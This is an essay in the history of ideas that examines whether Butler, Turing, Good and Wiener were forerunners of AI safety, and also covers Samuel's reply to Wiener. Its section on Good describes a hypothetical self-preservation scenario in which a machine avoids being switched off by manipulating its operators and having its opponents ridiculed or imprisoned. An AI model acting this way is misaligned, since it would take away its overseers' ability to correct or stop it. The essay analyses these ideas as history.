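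The plaque is defensible because Priestley's apparatus really did contain oxygen, whatever he called it. Two chemists can discuss the same gas without knowing it, but early writers on superhuman machines had no real object to refer to, since nobody had built one. People writing about imaginary machines are discussing the same thing only if their descriptions match, so a historian who attributes present terms to these writers cannot justify doing so by pointing to a real machine.

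Neither side defends explaining the past by its outcome, which was Butterfield's main target. Phrases like "an early step towards" and "came very close to" can suggest that Wiener wrote so that alignment research could begin, though nobody says this outright. Historians can, however, trace causes backwards from the present field if they have evidence for each link. Armitage worries that this method selects the parts of the past that led somewhere, which can make the outcome look more inevitable than it was.

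The disagreement is about judging the past by present standards, and it helps to separate error from blame. Hull thinks historians may say that a belief was false or an argument bad, since they rely on their own standards of truth and reasoning anyway. One history of Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the earth did not call anything right or wrong. Edward Bullard complained in a review that readers would never guess which of Kelvin's assumptions mattered. The assumption that there was no convection inside the earth was crucial, while the starting temperature made very little difference. Similarly, a historian of AI should say that Simon was wrong to forecast in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Whether the forecast was unreasonable is a separate question. Hull, for example, calls Darwin's belief in the inheritance of acquired characteristics mistaken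 but justified.

Hull is more suspicious of moral blame, and complains about historians who would never fault Darwin for getting heredity wrong but feel free to condemn him as a racist. Armitage, who wants history to contribute to human flourishing, thinks historians have been too reluctant to take up moral questions. The debate doesn't settle whether historians should assign moral blame, but Hull's treatment of Darwin's scientific method suggests a reasonable standard for those who do. Darwin didn't fully follow the official rules of scientific method of his time, but neither did most other scientists, so it is fair to judge him against what they did in practice. Anyone who accuses the AI pioneers of negligence should likewise compare them with other researchers of their day who had similar knowledge.

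### What a precursor claim has to show

Someone who calls Wiener a precursor of AI safety may be claiming one or more of four things, each of which needs its own evidence: that he used the same words as later researchers, worked on the same problem, influenced them, or intended to do what they do.

Matching words are the weakest evidence that two people had the same idea. Showing that they meant the same thing by a word requires their definitions and examples. In 1858 the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond announced that Descartes had correctly described reflexes about a century and a half before the Czech scientist George Prochaska. Canguilhem checked the passages and found that the phrase "reflected spirits" occurs only once in all of Descartes's work, where it explains behaviour that isn't strictly a reflex. Du Bois-Reymond also had reasons for wanting to find the idea in Descartes.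 A professor at Olmütz had just claimed the theory of reflexes for Prochaska and the Czech nation, and du Bois-Reymond was defending German science and a mechanistic philosophy of life. The same caution applies to the term "AI". *An introduction to the history of AI* observes that symbol manipulation, databases of if–then rules and machine learning have all gone by that name, though on the face of it they have very little in common.

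To claim that two people worked on the same problem, one needs to know what each would have accepted as a solution. Canguilhem says that most historians of biology treat the eighteenth-century scholar Maupertuis as a forerunner of genetics. Maupertuis studied how abnormalities pass down families, and used probability to decide whether a pattern in one family could be chance. Mendel wanted to follow separate traits through generations and count how often each appeared. He was not interested in the older questions about sex and the formation of the embryo. In Canguilhem's view, nobody before Mendel had posed his problem, so nobody could have partly solved it. Butler and a present-day alignment researcher may share a fear, but Butler's answer was to destroy the machines, which would not count as a solution to alignment.

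Canguilhem's full test also requires the two people to have asked identical questions for identical reasons, with identical guiding concepts defined by identical systems. This seems too strict, since two alignment researchers working twenty years apart might fail it. Even Alexandre Koyré, whom Canguilhem quotes on the dangers of the word "forerunner", grants in the same passage that an idea can start in one mind and mature in another, and that historians can trace this. A more useful test requires similarity only in the respects the claim depends on. If the claim is that Wiener saw how a machine could do harm by pursuing the purpose we gave it, he must have seen that, but he need not have had Bostrom's theory of rational agents.

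A claim that one work influenced another requires evidence of contact, and even a citation can mislead. Copernicus cited Aristarchus of Samos, who had put the sun at the centre of the universe, as an authority. Canguilhem still denies that Aristarchus was a precursor, because Copernicus was trying to build a rational system and not just to move the centre. Authors also cite predecessors whom they discovered after having the idea themselves. The best evidence of influence is therefore a sign that somebody read the earlier work first and then thought or did something different.

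The claim that an author intended to contribute to a later field is always false. As Koyré says, nobody has ever regarded himself as someone else's forerunner. But an author can intend to warn the public, start a line of research or set up an organisation, and later people can share those aims. The evidence for such an aim is whom the author addressed, what the author asked them to do, and what the author did next. Good's wish for an association to deal with the dangers of intelligent machines is better evidence than a paragraph expressing worry would be.

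The evidence a historian needs depends on the claim. A claim that someone had an idea before the present field did requires only evidence that they saw the same problem. A claim that the field got the idea from them also requires evidence of influence. A claim that they were doing AI safety before it had a name requires evidence that they were trying to do what its researchers now try to do. None of these claims requires the earlier work to use the same words as the present field, since matching words are mainly useful for finding candidates.

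### How much silence proves

Bostrom's claim that the pioneers mostly gave no thought to risk rests partly on an argument from silence. An invented example shows how much such an argument can prove.

Suppose a historian thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain researcher was worried about intelligent machines, then finds no printed warning from that researcher. Imagine 1,000 worried researchers and 1,000 unworried ones. If 20% of the worried researchers printed a warning, 800 printed none. If 2% of the unworried researchers printed one anyway, perhaps because an editor asked for it, 980 printed none. Of the 1,780 researchers who printed no warning, 800 were worried, so finding none should lower the historian's estimate only slightly, from 50% to about 45%.

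Now suppose that worried researchers print a warning 90% of the time. Then only 100 of the 1,080 silent researchers are worried, so the chance that a silent researcher was worried falls to about 9%. The estimate differs between the two cases because of what the historian knows about how often worried researchers print warnings, since the silence is the same in both.

Warnings are better evidence than silence in this example. If only 20% of worried researchers print a warning, there are 200 warnings from worried researchers and 20 from unworried ones, so there is about a 91% probability that a researcher who printed a warning was worried.

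A poor search makes silence even weaker evidence that a researcher was unworried. If worried researchers print warnings 90% of the time but the historian finds only half of all printed warnings, the chance that an apparently silent researcher was worried is about 36%, rather than the 9% it would be if the historian found them all. Authors can seem silent because they published their warnings in obscure places or used unfamiliar terms.

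A group's silence can be stronger evidence than one person's. Suppose ten colleagues were either all worried or all unworried, with even odds, and each decided independently whether to print a warning. Even at the 20% rate, silence from all ten lowers the chance that they were worried to about 12%. But if they kept quiet for a shared reason, such as not wanting to alarm the sponsor who paid for all their work, ten silences may be little better as evidence than one.

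The real percentages are unknown, but one can often tell whether a figure should be high or low. It should be low for a funding request like the Dartmouth proposal and much higher for a chapter on how computers will affect society.

### Questions to ask of an old text

A reader can check most claims about an early text on intelligent machines by asking six questions:

1. What did the author write, in the language of the time, and for whom?
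2. When did the author expect such machines, how did they think people would build them, and how did they expect the machines to treat us? If the text gives no answer, the reader should leave a blank and not fill it with a present-day expectation.
3. What harm did the author fear, and what did they want people to do about it?
4. Who read the text, and did it change what they thought or did?
5. If the text mentions no danger, how likely is it that a worried author would have mentioned one there?
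6. If the author seems to deserve blame, what did others in the same position know and do?

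## Butler, Turing and Good as forerunners

Histories that trace a line of warnings about AI nearly always include Samuel Butler, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. All three wrote that machines might come to surpass people. It is less clear that they were warning about the danger people discuss today, or that later writers got the idea from them.

### Butler's war on the machines

In the early 1860s Butler was a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, where he read and greatly admired Darwin's *Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he published an anonymous dialogue about it in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, late in 1862. The following June the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), signed "Cellarius".

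The letter is a mock natural history in which Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. He calls the watch a "little animal" that evolved from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines are selected for their usefulness to man, much as plants and animals are shaped by natural selection. Butler argues that people are creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that "in the course of ages" people will find themselves the inferior race.

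Butler then describes life under the machines, which sounds rather pleasant. The machines will have no evil passions, and will treat us as we treat horses and dogs, because they will need us to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Man will "continue to exist, nay even to improve", and Butler compares this to the happiness that sheep and cattle have gained from our eating them. He doesn't call for war to the death and the destruction of every machine until the last full paragraph. He adds that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that our servitude has already begun.

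Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, labels the letter "relinquishment of machine technology recommended", but its extract omits the passage about kindly masters and stops before the final twist. With both restored, the letter is hard to read as a policy proposal. Butler has counted the lever, the wedge and the screw as machines, so a ban on "every machine of every sort" would include them, and the obvious impossibility of such a ban is his punchline.

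The timeline also calls the letter an early account of existential risk. Butler did not expect the machines to kill us, but this description is easier to defend because many people now count a permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survives.

Butler's 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon* better supports the label. A traveller finds a country that destroyed most of its machinery some five hundred years earlier, after a scholar wrote a treatise against it. The scholar fears the speed at which machines are improving, rather than any existing machine, and wants to check that progress "while we can still check it". He doubts that it will ever be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense. He admits that people would die without any machines, so he would abolish only the inventions of the last three hundred years. The comfortable prospect of living as the machines'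 pets appears again, but here the scholar attributes it to complacent opponents and rejects it with horror.

Butler's *Erewhon* contains a real argument for giving up a technology, but an Erewhonian scholar makes it, and the novel treats the result as a disaster. A civil war is said to have killed half the population. The Erewhonians spent years arguing over whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen used, and finally banned all machines invented in the previous 271 years, a limit just long enough to include it. The narrator calls them "quick to offer up common sense at the shrine of logic" and says that they cut their own throats in the matter of machinery. Another scholar replies that machines are only extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies.

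### What Butler said he meant

Some reviewers thought the machine chapters were meant to make Darwin look ridiculous. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin, catalogued as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*. He called the idea that machines would supplant mankind an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first developed "for mere fun". In the novel he wanted to show how easily a clever writer can make an absurd proposition plausible. His concealed target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature.

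Butler repeated this in public. His *Preface to Second Edition* (1872) calls the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and hints at the bishop's book without naming it. He told Darwin in another letter, *Letter no. 8361*, that the new edition would set the record straight about his "having intended no villainy by the machines". So people who cite Butler as the first to warn of AI are citing an argument he offered as an example of bad reasoning.

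Butler was writing to Darwin, whom he admired and was afraid of having offended, so he had a motive to play down any mockery. But he could have done that just as well by saying that he had extended Darwin's theory to machines in earnest. Since he didn't need to call the machine theory absurd, the fact that he did makes it more likely that he thought so.

In 1880 Butler traced the 1863 letter to a serious question, whether living things might be nothing more than very complicated machines. If they were, a complicated enough machine might count as alive. He said he could not remember exactly where he had stood in 1863, but he recalled sending the same newspaper a second letter, which treated machines as limbs, and believing that one more. The *Preface to the Revised Edition* (1901) confirms that the second letter became the basis of the reply in *Erewhon*. That letter also led him to a theory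 of habit and heredity that he still thought "quite sound". He seems to have been serious about the line between life and mechanism, but not about the danger of machines overtaking us.

The reviewers of 1872 mistook a joke about machines for an attack on Darwin because evolution was the controversy of the day. Recent readers who worry about AI make a different mistake and take the joke for a warning about AI.

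Whatever Butler intended, the danger his fictional scholar describes in *Erewhon* is close to the present worry that people will hand over control a little at a time. People become dependent on machines because each new one is profitable, until "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Bostrom's worry about a superintelligence that pursues a badly chosen aim is very different, since nobody in *Erewhon* gives a machine the wrong goal.

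### Turing on the radio

Turing knew Butler's novel well. His mother remembered that he was particularly fond of it in his late teens, and thought it had possibly set him thinking about how to build an intelligent machine. If she was right, the book that supposedly recommended giving up machines encouraged him to make one. Her memory may be unreliable, but Turing listed the machine chapters in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, which is firmer evidence that he had read the book.

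The sentence for which people now remember Turing as a forerunner comes from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk he gave on *The '51 Society*. This was a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service produced in Manchester, in which a guest gave a talk and a panel discussed it. The regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman, Turing's colleague, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. The programme was designed to start an argument, and Turing was addressing the general public. The catalogue of his papers lists the talk as a lecture given to the "'51 Society" at Manchester, which makes the programme sound like a club.

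Near the end of his talk, Turing asks his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines are possible, and considers what would follow from building them. He expects great opposition unless religious toleration has advanced a good deal since Galileo. Intellectuals would also object, for fear of losing their jobs, but they would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. The machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". Turing concludes that sooner or later we should "expect the machines to take control", in the manner that Butler's *Erewhon* describes.

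*AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes the line but replaces the reference to *Erewhon* with an ellipsis. The omission is unfortunate in a history of how ideas spread, because the missing words are the clearest proof in the timeline that one of its authors had read another.

The missing words also affect the meaning, because the machines in *Erewhon* gain power through people's growing dependence on them, not by seizing it. Turing may therefore have had in mind something more gradual than "take control" now suggests. He may also have been teasing his critics. In 1949 he told The Times that machines might eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms. A Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, then wrote to the paper urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from such work. He added that even materialists might need to guard against hostile machines, as Butler's Erewhonians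 had.

*Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) is the more sober of the two talks. It was the second lecture in a BBC series on automatic calculating machines, broadcast on 15 May and repeated on 3 July. The Turing archive gives the station as the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow service. Turing mainly defended the view that one can reasonably call a digital computer a brain. Only towards the end did he raise the danger that a thinking machine might be cleverer than its makers, "and then where should we be?" Even if people managed to keep such machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at the right moments, the human species would still be humbled. Pigs or rats might also surpass us one day, but not for millions of years, whereas machines, if they did so at all, would almost certainly do so within a thousand. He called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote".

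Turing gave a thousand years as an upper limit, not a forecast. In the same talk he thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer questions so well that people would struggle to tell it from a man. But he also called the danger remote, which he would hardly have done if he had expected humans to lose control of the world within a few decades.

Turing recommended very little in either talk, and did not ask anyone to stop, slow down or work on safeguards. In the BBC lecture he refused to comfort his listeners by naming a human ability that machines could never imitate. He did hope that nobody would put much effort into giving machines a human shape, and thought the results would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers. He had ended his 1950 paper with the hope that machines would eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields. In the same paper, he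 treated the feeling that thinking machines would be "too dreadful" as a poor reason for denying that they were possible.

People have disagreed about how seriously Turing meant his remarks about machines since 1949, when the British Medical Journal suggested that he had probably not meant one about machines and sonnets to be taken too seriously. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the passages about machines taking over "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thought Turing was gently mocking people who panic about AI, but with a serious edge. Hearing him speak might have helped settle the question, but no recording of Turing survives, according to The Aperiodical, a mathematics website.

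How seriously Turing meant his remarks probably depends on the remark. He claimed repeatedly between 1947 and 1951, in technical work as well as on the air, that machines could overtake us in intellect, and there is little reason to doubt that he meant it. The line about machines taking control appears among jokes at intellectuals' expense and takes its imagery from a satire. It may still have been a sincere prediction, but it wasn't a call to action. The danger he described also differs somewhat from the one discussed today. In the BBC lecture, the danger is that we would lose our position as the cleverest species, and he doesn't mention machines harming us because they have the wrong aims.

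### Good, from 1959 to 1982

Good, a mathematician and statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, comes much closer to present-day AI safety. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he argued that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the situation. The important thing would therefore be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

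Good wrote without satire, and in a few sentences he set out several of the field's later ideas: that machines could improve machines, that extinction could result, and that the machine must have the right aim. He did not explain how to give a machine such an aim or suggest that doing so would be difficult, though that difficulty is much of what researchers now mean by the alignment problem.

Good's best-known paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (usually dated 1965), gave the name "intelligence explosion" to the process of machines designing ever better machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it would be the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to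 keep it under control.

Writers on AI risk often quote that proviso, but the paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and most of the paper is about how to do it. He presents the danger as a condition on his hope for the machine, and the condition is odd because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it.

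By 1970 Good was giving the danger much more attention. He wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the effects would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to consider them. He wanted someone to start an association to do this, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. His argument depended on the size of the effects, not on the machine arriving soon, so he had already answered the claim made by participants in the 1972 meeting that it was too early to speculate.

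In the same paper, Good objected to relying on the power switch. Turing had mentioned turning off the power as a possible way to keep machines subservient. Good assumed that others had proposed this as a safeguard, and described step by step how it could fail. The machine could recommend its own operators and advise paying them well. It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later imprisoned or executed. Until near the end, it would need no physical force, only advice that people were willing to take. Good concluded that we should watch the motivation of machines, "just as we should with politicians".

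This is recognisably the present worry, but Good had an unusual view of the worst outcome. If machines replaced us and were not conscious, he wrote, the world would be pointless, with a utility of zero. He thought this better than the many past societies in which a few people lived in luxury and most in misery, because the utility of those societies was negative. People who now put extinction first among the dangers of AI tend to compare it with the good future it would prevent, whereas Good compared it with some of the worst parts of the past.

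In 1982 Good considered how to make a machine ethical when philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years. One possibility was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. This reverses the order proposed in 1959, in which the machine would have the right aim from the beginning. It also seems to conflict with the 1970 warning that a machine could talk its way out of being switched off, since such a machine could presumably also talk us into a convenient theory of ethics. We would have to trust its motives before accepting its answer. Good may have had a reply to this, and he said only that the approach "cannot be ruled out".

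Good saw both utopia and extermination as possible in 1959, was mainly hopeful in 1965, discussed the danger most fully in 1970, and by 1982 was considering whether the machine might help with the problem it posed. His views therefore did not move steadily from hope to fear. Even this pattern is uncertain, because Muehlhauser chose the passages from 1959, 1970 and 1982 for what they add to the case that AI is dangerous, so they probably make Good look more worried than he generally was.

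### The change of mind in 1998

Good reportedly also reversed himself late in life. *Our Final Invention* (2013), by the documentary film-maker James Barrat, is the source for this, and quotes an unpublished autobiographical statement that Good wrote in the third person in 1998. Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings.

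The statement is quite strong evidence of what Good thought in 1998. He was describing his current opinion in his own words, so hindsight is not much of a problem. But it reached the public through one author, who was writing a book about the dangers of AI and had a strong reason to choose its most alarming lines. Without the full document in print, readers cannot tell how much weight Good gave those lines. "Suspects" is also a cautious word, and the tone of the statement is playful.

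The statement is much poorer evidence about earlier decades. It doesn't date Good's change of mind, and it gives international competition as the reason, whereas in 1959 and 1970 he stressed the machines' motivation. Using it to show that Good was sounding an alarm in 1965 is a default-expectation error, because it attributes to him at 48 the expectations he held at 81.

### Who learned from whom

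The link from Butler to Turing is clear because Turing named *Erewhon*. Wiener used Butler too. But both could have borrowed a vivid picture from Butler's argument without taking the argument seriously, and Turing, at least, did not adopt any recommendation from it.

Whether Turing and Good influenced each other is harder to establish. They were colleagues with a shared interest in thinking machines, so Good could have learned Turing's opinions without hearing him on the radio. But they expected machines to advance rapidly for different reasons. In the 1951 talk, Turing's machines improve by learning and conversation, while Good's improve by designing their successors. The resemblance between their published remarks does not show whether one prompted the other or they worked the idea out together.

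Good's 1965 paper did have readers. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, whom *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, repeated its opening line almost word for word, too closely for coincidence, though he softened "depends" to "may depend". He added that the machine might instead take over and make people redundant. The organisers of the 1972 meeting at Lake Como also used a paper by Good as reading.

Good's most important reader was Vinge, whose 1993 essay quotes Good's definition. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. This doesn't prove that Vinge got the idea from Good, since he had been writing about superhuman intelligence for a decade by then. But it documents a route by which Good's idea of an intelligence explosion could have reached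 the Extropians and the early alignment writers.

No comparable route of influence is known for Good's 1970 paper, which appeared in a journal of environmental studies and discusses the power switch, the association and the concern with motivation. Muehlhauser quoted it at length in 2012, but he found no good idea in the old literature that was new to him, so he had not learned the argument about the power switch from reading Good. It may have reached him through someone who had read the paper, or others may have thought of it independently.

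## What the cyberneticists feared

Good argued in 1970 that a clever machine could talk people out of switching it off. Wiener (1960) had already raised a simpler problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which was that people might not know until too late that they ought to switch it off. The article, which Wiener adapted from a lecture to American scientists in Chicago and published in Science in May 1960, is the main evidence for the claim that the cyberneticists foresaw the alignment problem.

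### Wiener's argument in 1960

Wiener argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them dangerous as well as effective. He began by attacking the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People took this to mean that makers would always control their machines, since they could change a machine's policy whenever they liked, and so they dismissed Butler's idea that machines might take control.

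His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts) on an IBM computer. In the simplest kind of game-playing program, the programmer gives a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces lost or how freely the rest can move. The machine scores every legal move this way and plays the one with the highest total. Because the weights never change, an opponent who finds a trick can keep using it. A learning program stops from time to time and reviews past games to find the weights that best fit the wins. It then plays with the new weights, so the old tricks may fail.

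Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it, and so had escaped from its maker's "completely effective control". But he noted that the machines could only reweigh factors that someone had given them, finished off won games clumsily, and played chess no better than a fair amateur. Friends of his expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a forecast.

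The second step of the argument is about speed and doesn't require machines to be more intelligent than people. Wiener accepted that we may eventually be able to understand any machine, but if it works much faster than we do, we may understand what it was doing only long after it has finished. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients have sound muscles but fall over because they get no information about the position of their limbs. Similarly, being able to switch a machine off doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to do it.

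If people can't correct a machine along the way, the result depends on the aim they gave it at the start. Wiener concluded that when we use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to intervene, we must make certain that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". People now remember the article for this sentence.

Most of his examples are wishes that come true in the wrong way. The sorcerer's apprentice gets a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In a more ordinary case, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier.

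The best example is nuclear war. Wiener thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The machines would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what we want for our country, the machine might achieve "a nominal victory on points" by sacrificing national survival. Unlike the factory owner, who could have chosen a better target, the general has to use a substitute.

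Wiener also compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Wiener wrote that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, and that as machines operate at a higher level, the dominance Butler described comes nearer. This danger differs from the literal obedience that makes the broom and the bottle factory harmful, because the Greek slave gains power by being better than his master at deciding what to do.

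### What the famous sentence leaves out

*Toward Ethical AIED* (Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes, 2022), a chapter on the ethics of AI in education, quotes Wiener's sentence about purpose and calls it a "profound and to date largely disregarded" caution. The chapter has Wiener saying that "we cannot interfere" with the machines' operation, but his article in Science has "cannot efficiently interfere". He meant that we might be able to interfere, but too late or without knowing what to do.

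Quoting the sentence alone also hides what kind of article it comes from. Nearly half of the text explains how machines play games and how this differs from the mathematical theory of games. On a generous count, about a third is about machines with the wrong purpose or people's inability to correct them in time. The article ends with the responsibility of scientists rather than how to specify a machine's goals. Wiener described scientists' work as part of a process so slow that fifty years are like a day in one person's life. He called the development of science "our main subject of inquiry", and asked how scientists could judge whether their work served the ends they cared about. He rejected the assumption that the faster we rush to use new powers, the better.

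Wiener's other writings gave more weight to different dangers. In 1949 The New York Times asked him for an essay on the machine age, then rejected two drafts. The second draft already used the monkey's paw and warned that machines would do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". It also forecast factories with almost no employees and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". In extracts published by Vice, he also considered disobedience, writing that every degree of independence we give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", and he saw no reason to expect machines to be well disposed to us.

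The draft is good evidence that Wiener had the idea of a badly chosen wish a decade before the Science article. But retellings have mixed up the two texts. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, a reprint of the Pessimists Archive article, presents the line about a nominal victory on points as part of the 1949 essay, although it comes from the 1960 article's discussion of learning machines and war games.

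In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued human muscle, and he expected the second to devalue routine mental work. He compared automatic machines to slave labour, because anyone who competes with slaves for work has to accept the conditions of slaves. He expected unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. He considered a French friar's suggestion that a machine might one day govern, but thought such machines far too crude to take power on their own. He was more afraid that some people would use them to control everyone else.

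By 1964, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener regarded unemployment from automation as "no longer conjectural" but a serious difficulty of modern society. That February, a few weeks before his death, he answered 34 questions in a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, and only three of his answers are about machines working to the wrong criterion. This count is at most a rough guide to the relative size of his worries, because the interviewer chose the questions. But Wiener was free to answer as he liked when the magazine asked whether machines might get the upper hand, and he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

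Wiener thought that people worshipped gadgets and would hand decisions over to them out of laziness or cowardice. He estimated that people were using computers intelligently in 10 per cent of cases, and said that in many of the rest they were trying to buy intelligence they did not have. He expected machines to take many more jobs, and thought society would therefore have to stop valuing people by the jobs they did. In 1960 he had used the example of an overproducing factory to illustrate an order carried out too literally. Now he used it to argue that automation no longer fitted with laissez-faire economics, because one factory could make more than the whole market could buy.

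He said that robots taking over the earth was science fiction, unless people decided to "leave it all to 'Tin Mike'", his name for the machine. If people turned out to be less clever than their machines, he said, the result would be suicide rather than murder. By default, he expected machines with no particular ill will and people who gave up control because it was easier. He came closest to the alignment problem when the interviewer asked about military computers. He said that an officer who trains a machine on war games had better be sure that the criterion for winning is what the officer really wants "and not a formalization of what you want".

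### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who had written the IBM checkers program that was Wiener's main example, replied in Science on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. He reused Wiener's title and added "A Refutation".

In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel defends the belief Wiener had attacked. He argues that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either its programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones it derives from these by the programmer's rules. To think otherwise, he writes, is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

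*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in the business magazine Fortune, gives the fullest account of Samuel's reasoning. Samuel thought that programs would modify their own rules, and even the way they modified them, and that machines would program other machines and design more powerful ones. But he thought that at each stage someone would first have to show the machine how to proceed, and would need a better understanding of the process to do so. In his view, it takes more intelligence to teach a machine to be intelligent than the machine will have.

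This is a stronger argument than the line about genies. If machines can improve only when people understand them better, human control should grow with the machines' abilities, and Wiener was wrong to fear that those abilities would outgrow it.

Samuel's own program seems to be a counterexample. He understood how it learned, because he had written the rules for learning, but he could not predict which weights it would settle on or which move it would make in a given position. Samuel said that the program had no knowledge a person could not have, and that it beat him because it could carry out in a few seconds a detailed, unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the machine is wiser than its maker. But it does not answer Wiener's argument about speed, because if an analysis takes years to follow, nobody can check it in time.

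Wiener's argument about purpose also doesn't require the machine to have a will. The owner of the bottle factory specifies maximum productivity in advance, and the machine pursues it. This case fits Samuel's description, yet the owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel's refutation works best against the comparison with slaves, which does suggest that the machine has wishes of its own. It works less well for the subsidiary intentions he mentioned. Decades later, Omohundro based a case for the danger of AI on the aims that a machine would derive from almost any goal.

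Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception to his argument. People might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of them. Some researchers were already working on machines made of artificial neurons, whose connections grew stronger when the machine responded correctly. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron had learned to recognise letters and numbers this way. Samuel thought nobody knew enough about the brain's connections to make a reasonable copy, and guessed that success was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

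Burck also cited an estimate by others that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. The arithmetic is badly wrong. Burck gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10.5 billion at those prices. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the total would be about $1 trillion, a millionth of the printed figure. A correct estimate would still not have shown how to connect the cells.

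Developers now train AI systems made of artificial neurons, so the case Samuel set aside has become the usual one. It would be unfair to blame him for setting it aside, because in 1964 the other approach, writing out rules for solving problems, was getting better results. His argument is also much more convincing for rule-based machines. He and a present-day critic may disagree mainly about how people will build AI.

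### Who else answered

Some people in AI did answer the cyberneticists. Samuel answered Wiener by name in the same journal within months, and Freethink reproduces a 1960 newspaper story in which IBM experts assured readers that electronic brains would not take over. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He wrote that some problems that seemed to need human intelligence should "in all justice" be delegated to machines. U.S. News & World Report also asked Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, about stopping computers. Fano thought that trying to stop them would be like trying to keep a river from the sea, and that people should build dams to control the flow.

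Samuel did not speak for everyone in the field. Burck placed him near its centre, with Simon and Minsky among the optimists who expected much more of machines. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had written about pattern recognition with the AI researcher Oliver Selfridge, was more worried than Samuel about how people would use machines. Neisser told Burck that if machines thought as men do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear men. But human beings always serve many motives at once, while a computer pursues only the problem assigned to it. Neisser thought this did no harm in technical work, where success is easy to define, but mattered a great deal in social, military and moral decisions, where our standards are as complicated as our motives. Another researcher saw the same quality as the machine's great merit, because the machine could think without irrelevant emotions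 or immoral drives.

David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler made a case in *Science* that is even closer to Wiener's. They feared that people would use computers to escape responsibility, and that military systems would react too fast for the people nominally in charge. They argued that until we know better what we want from machines, we should not let them make decisions about human affairs without real human involvement.

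Burck thought this one-sided, arguing that a company that left its judgment to a machine would lose business to smarter competitors, so firms have a strong incentive to notice such mistakes. This is probably the best reply to the bottle factory example, but it works only when the mistake is small enough for someone to survive it and for others to learn from it. It doesn't answer the concern about Wiener's war machine. Burck did say that military experts were already studying the problem of speed, and he took the existence of the warnings as evidence that people would heed them.

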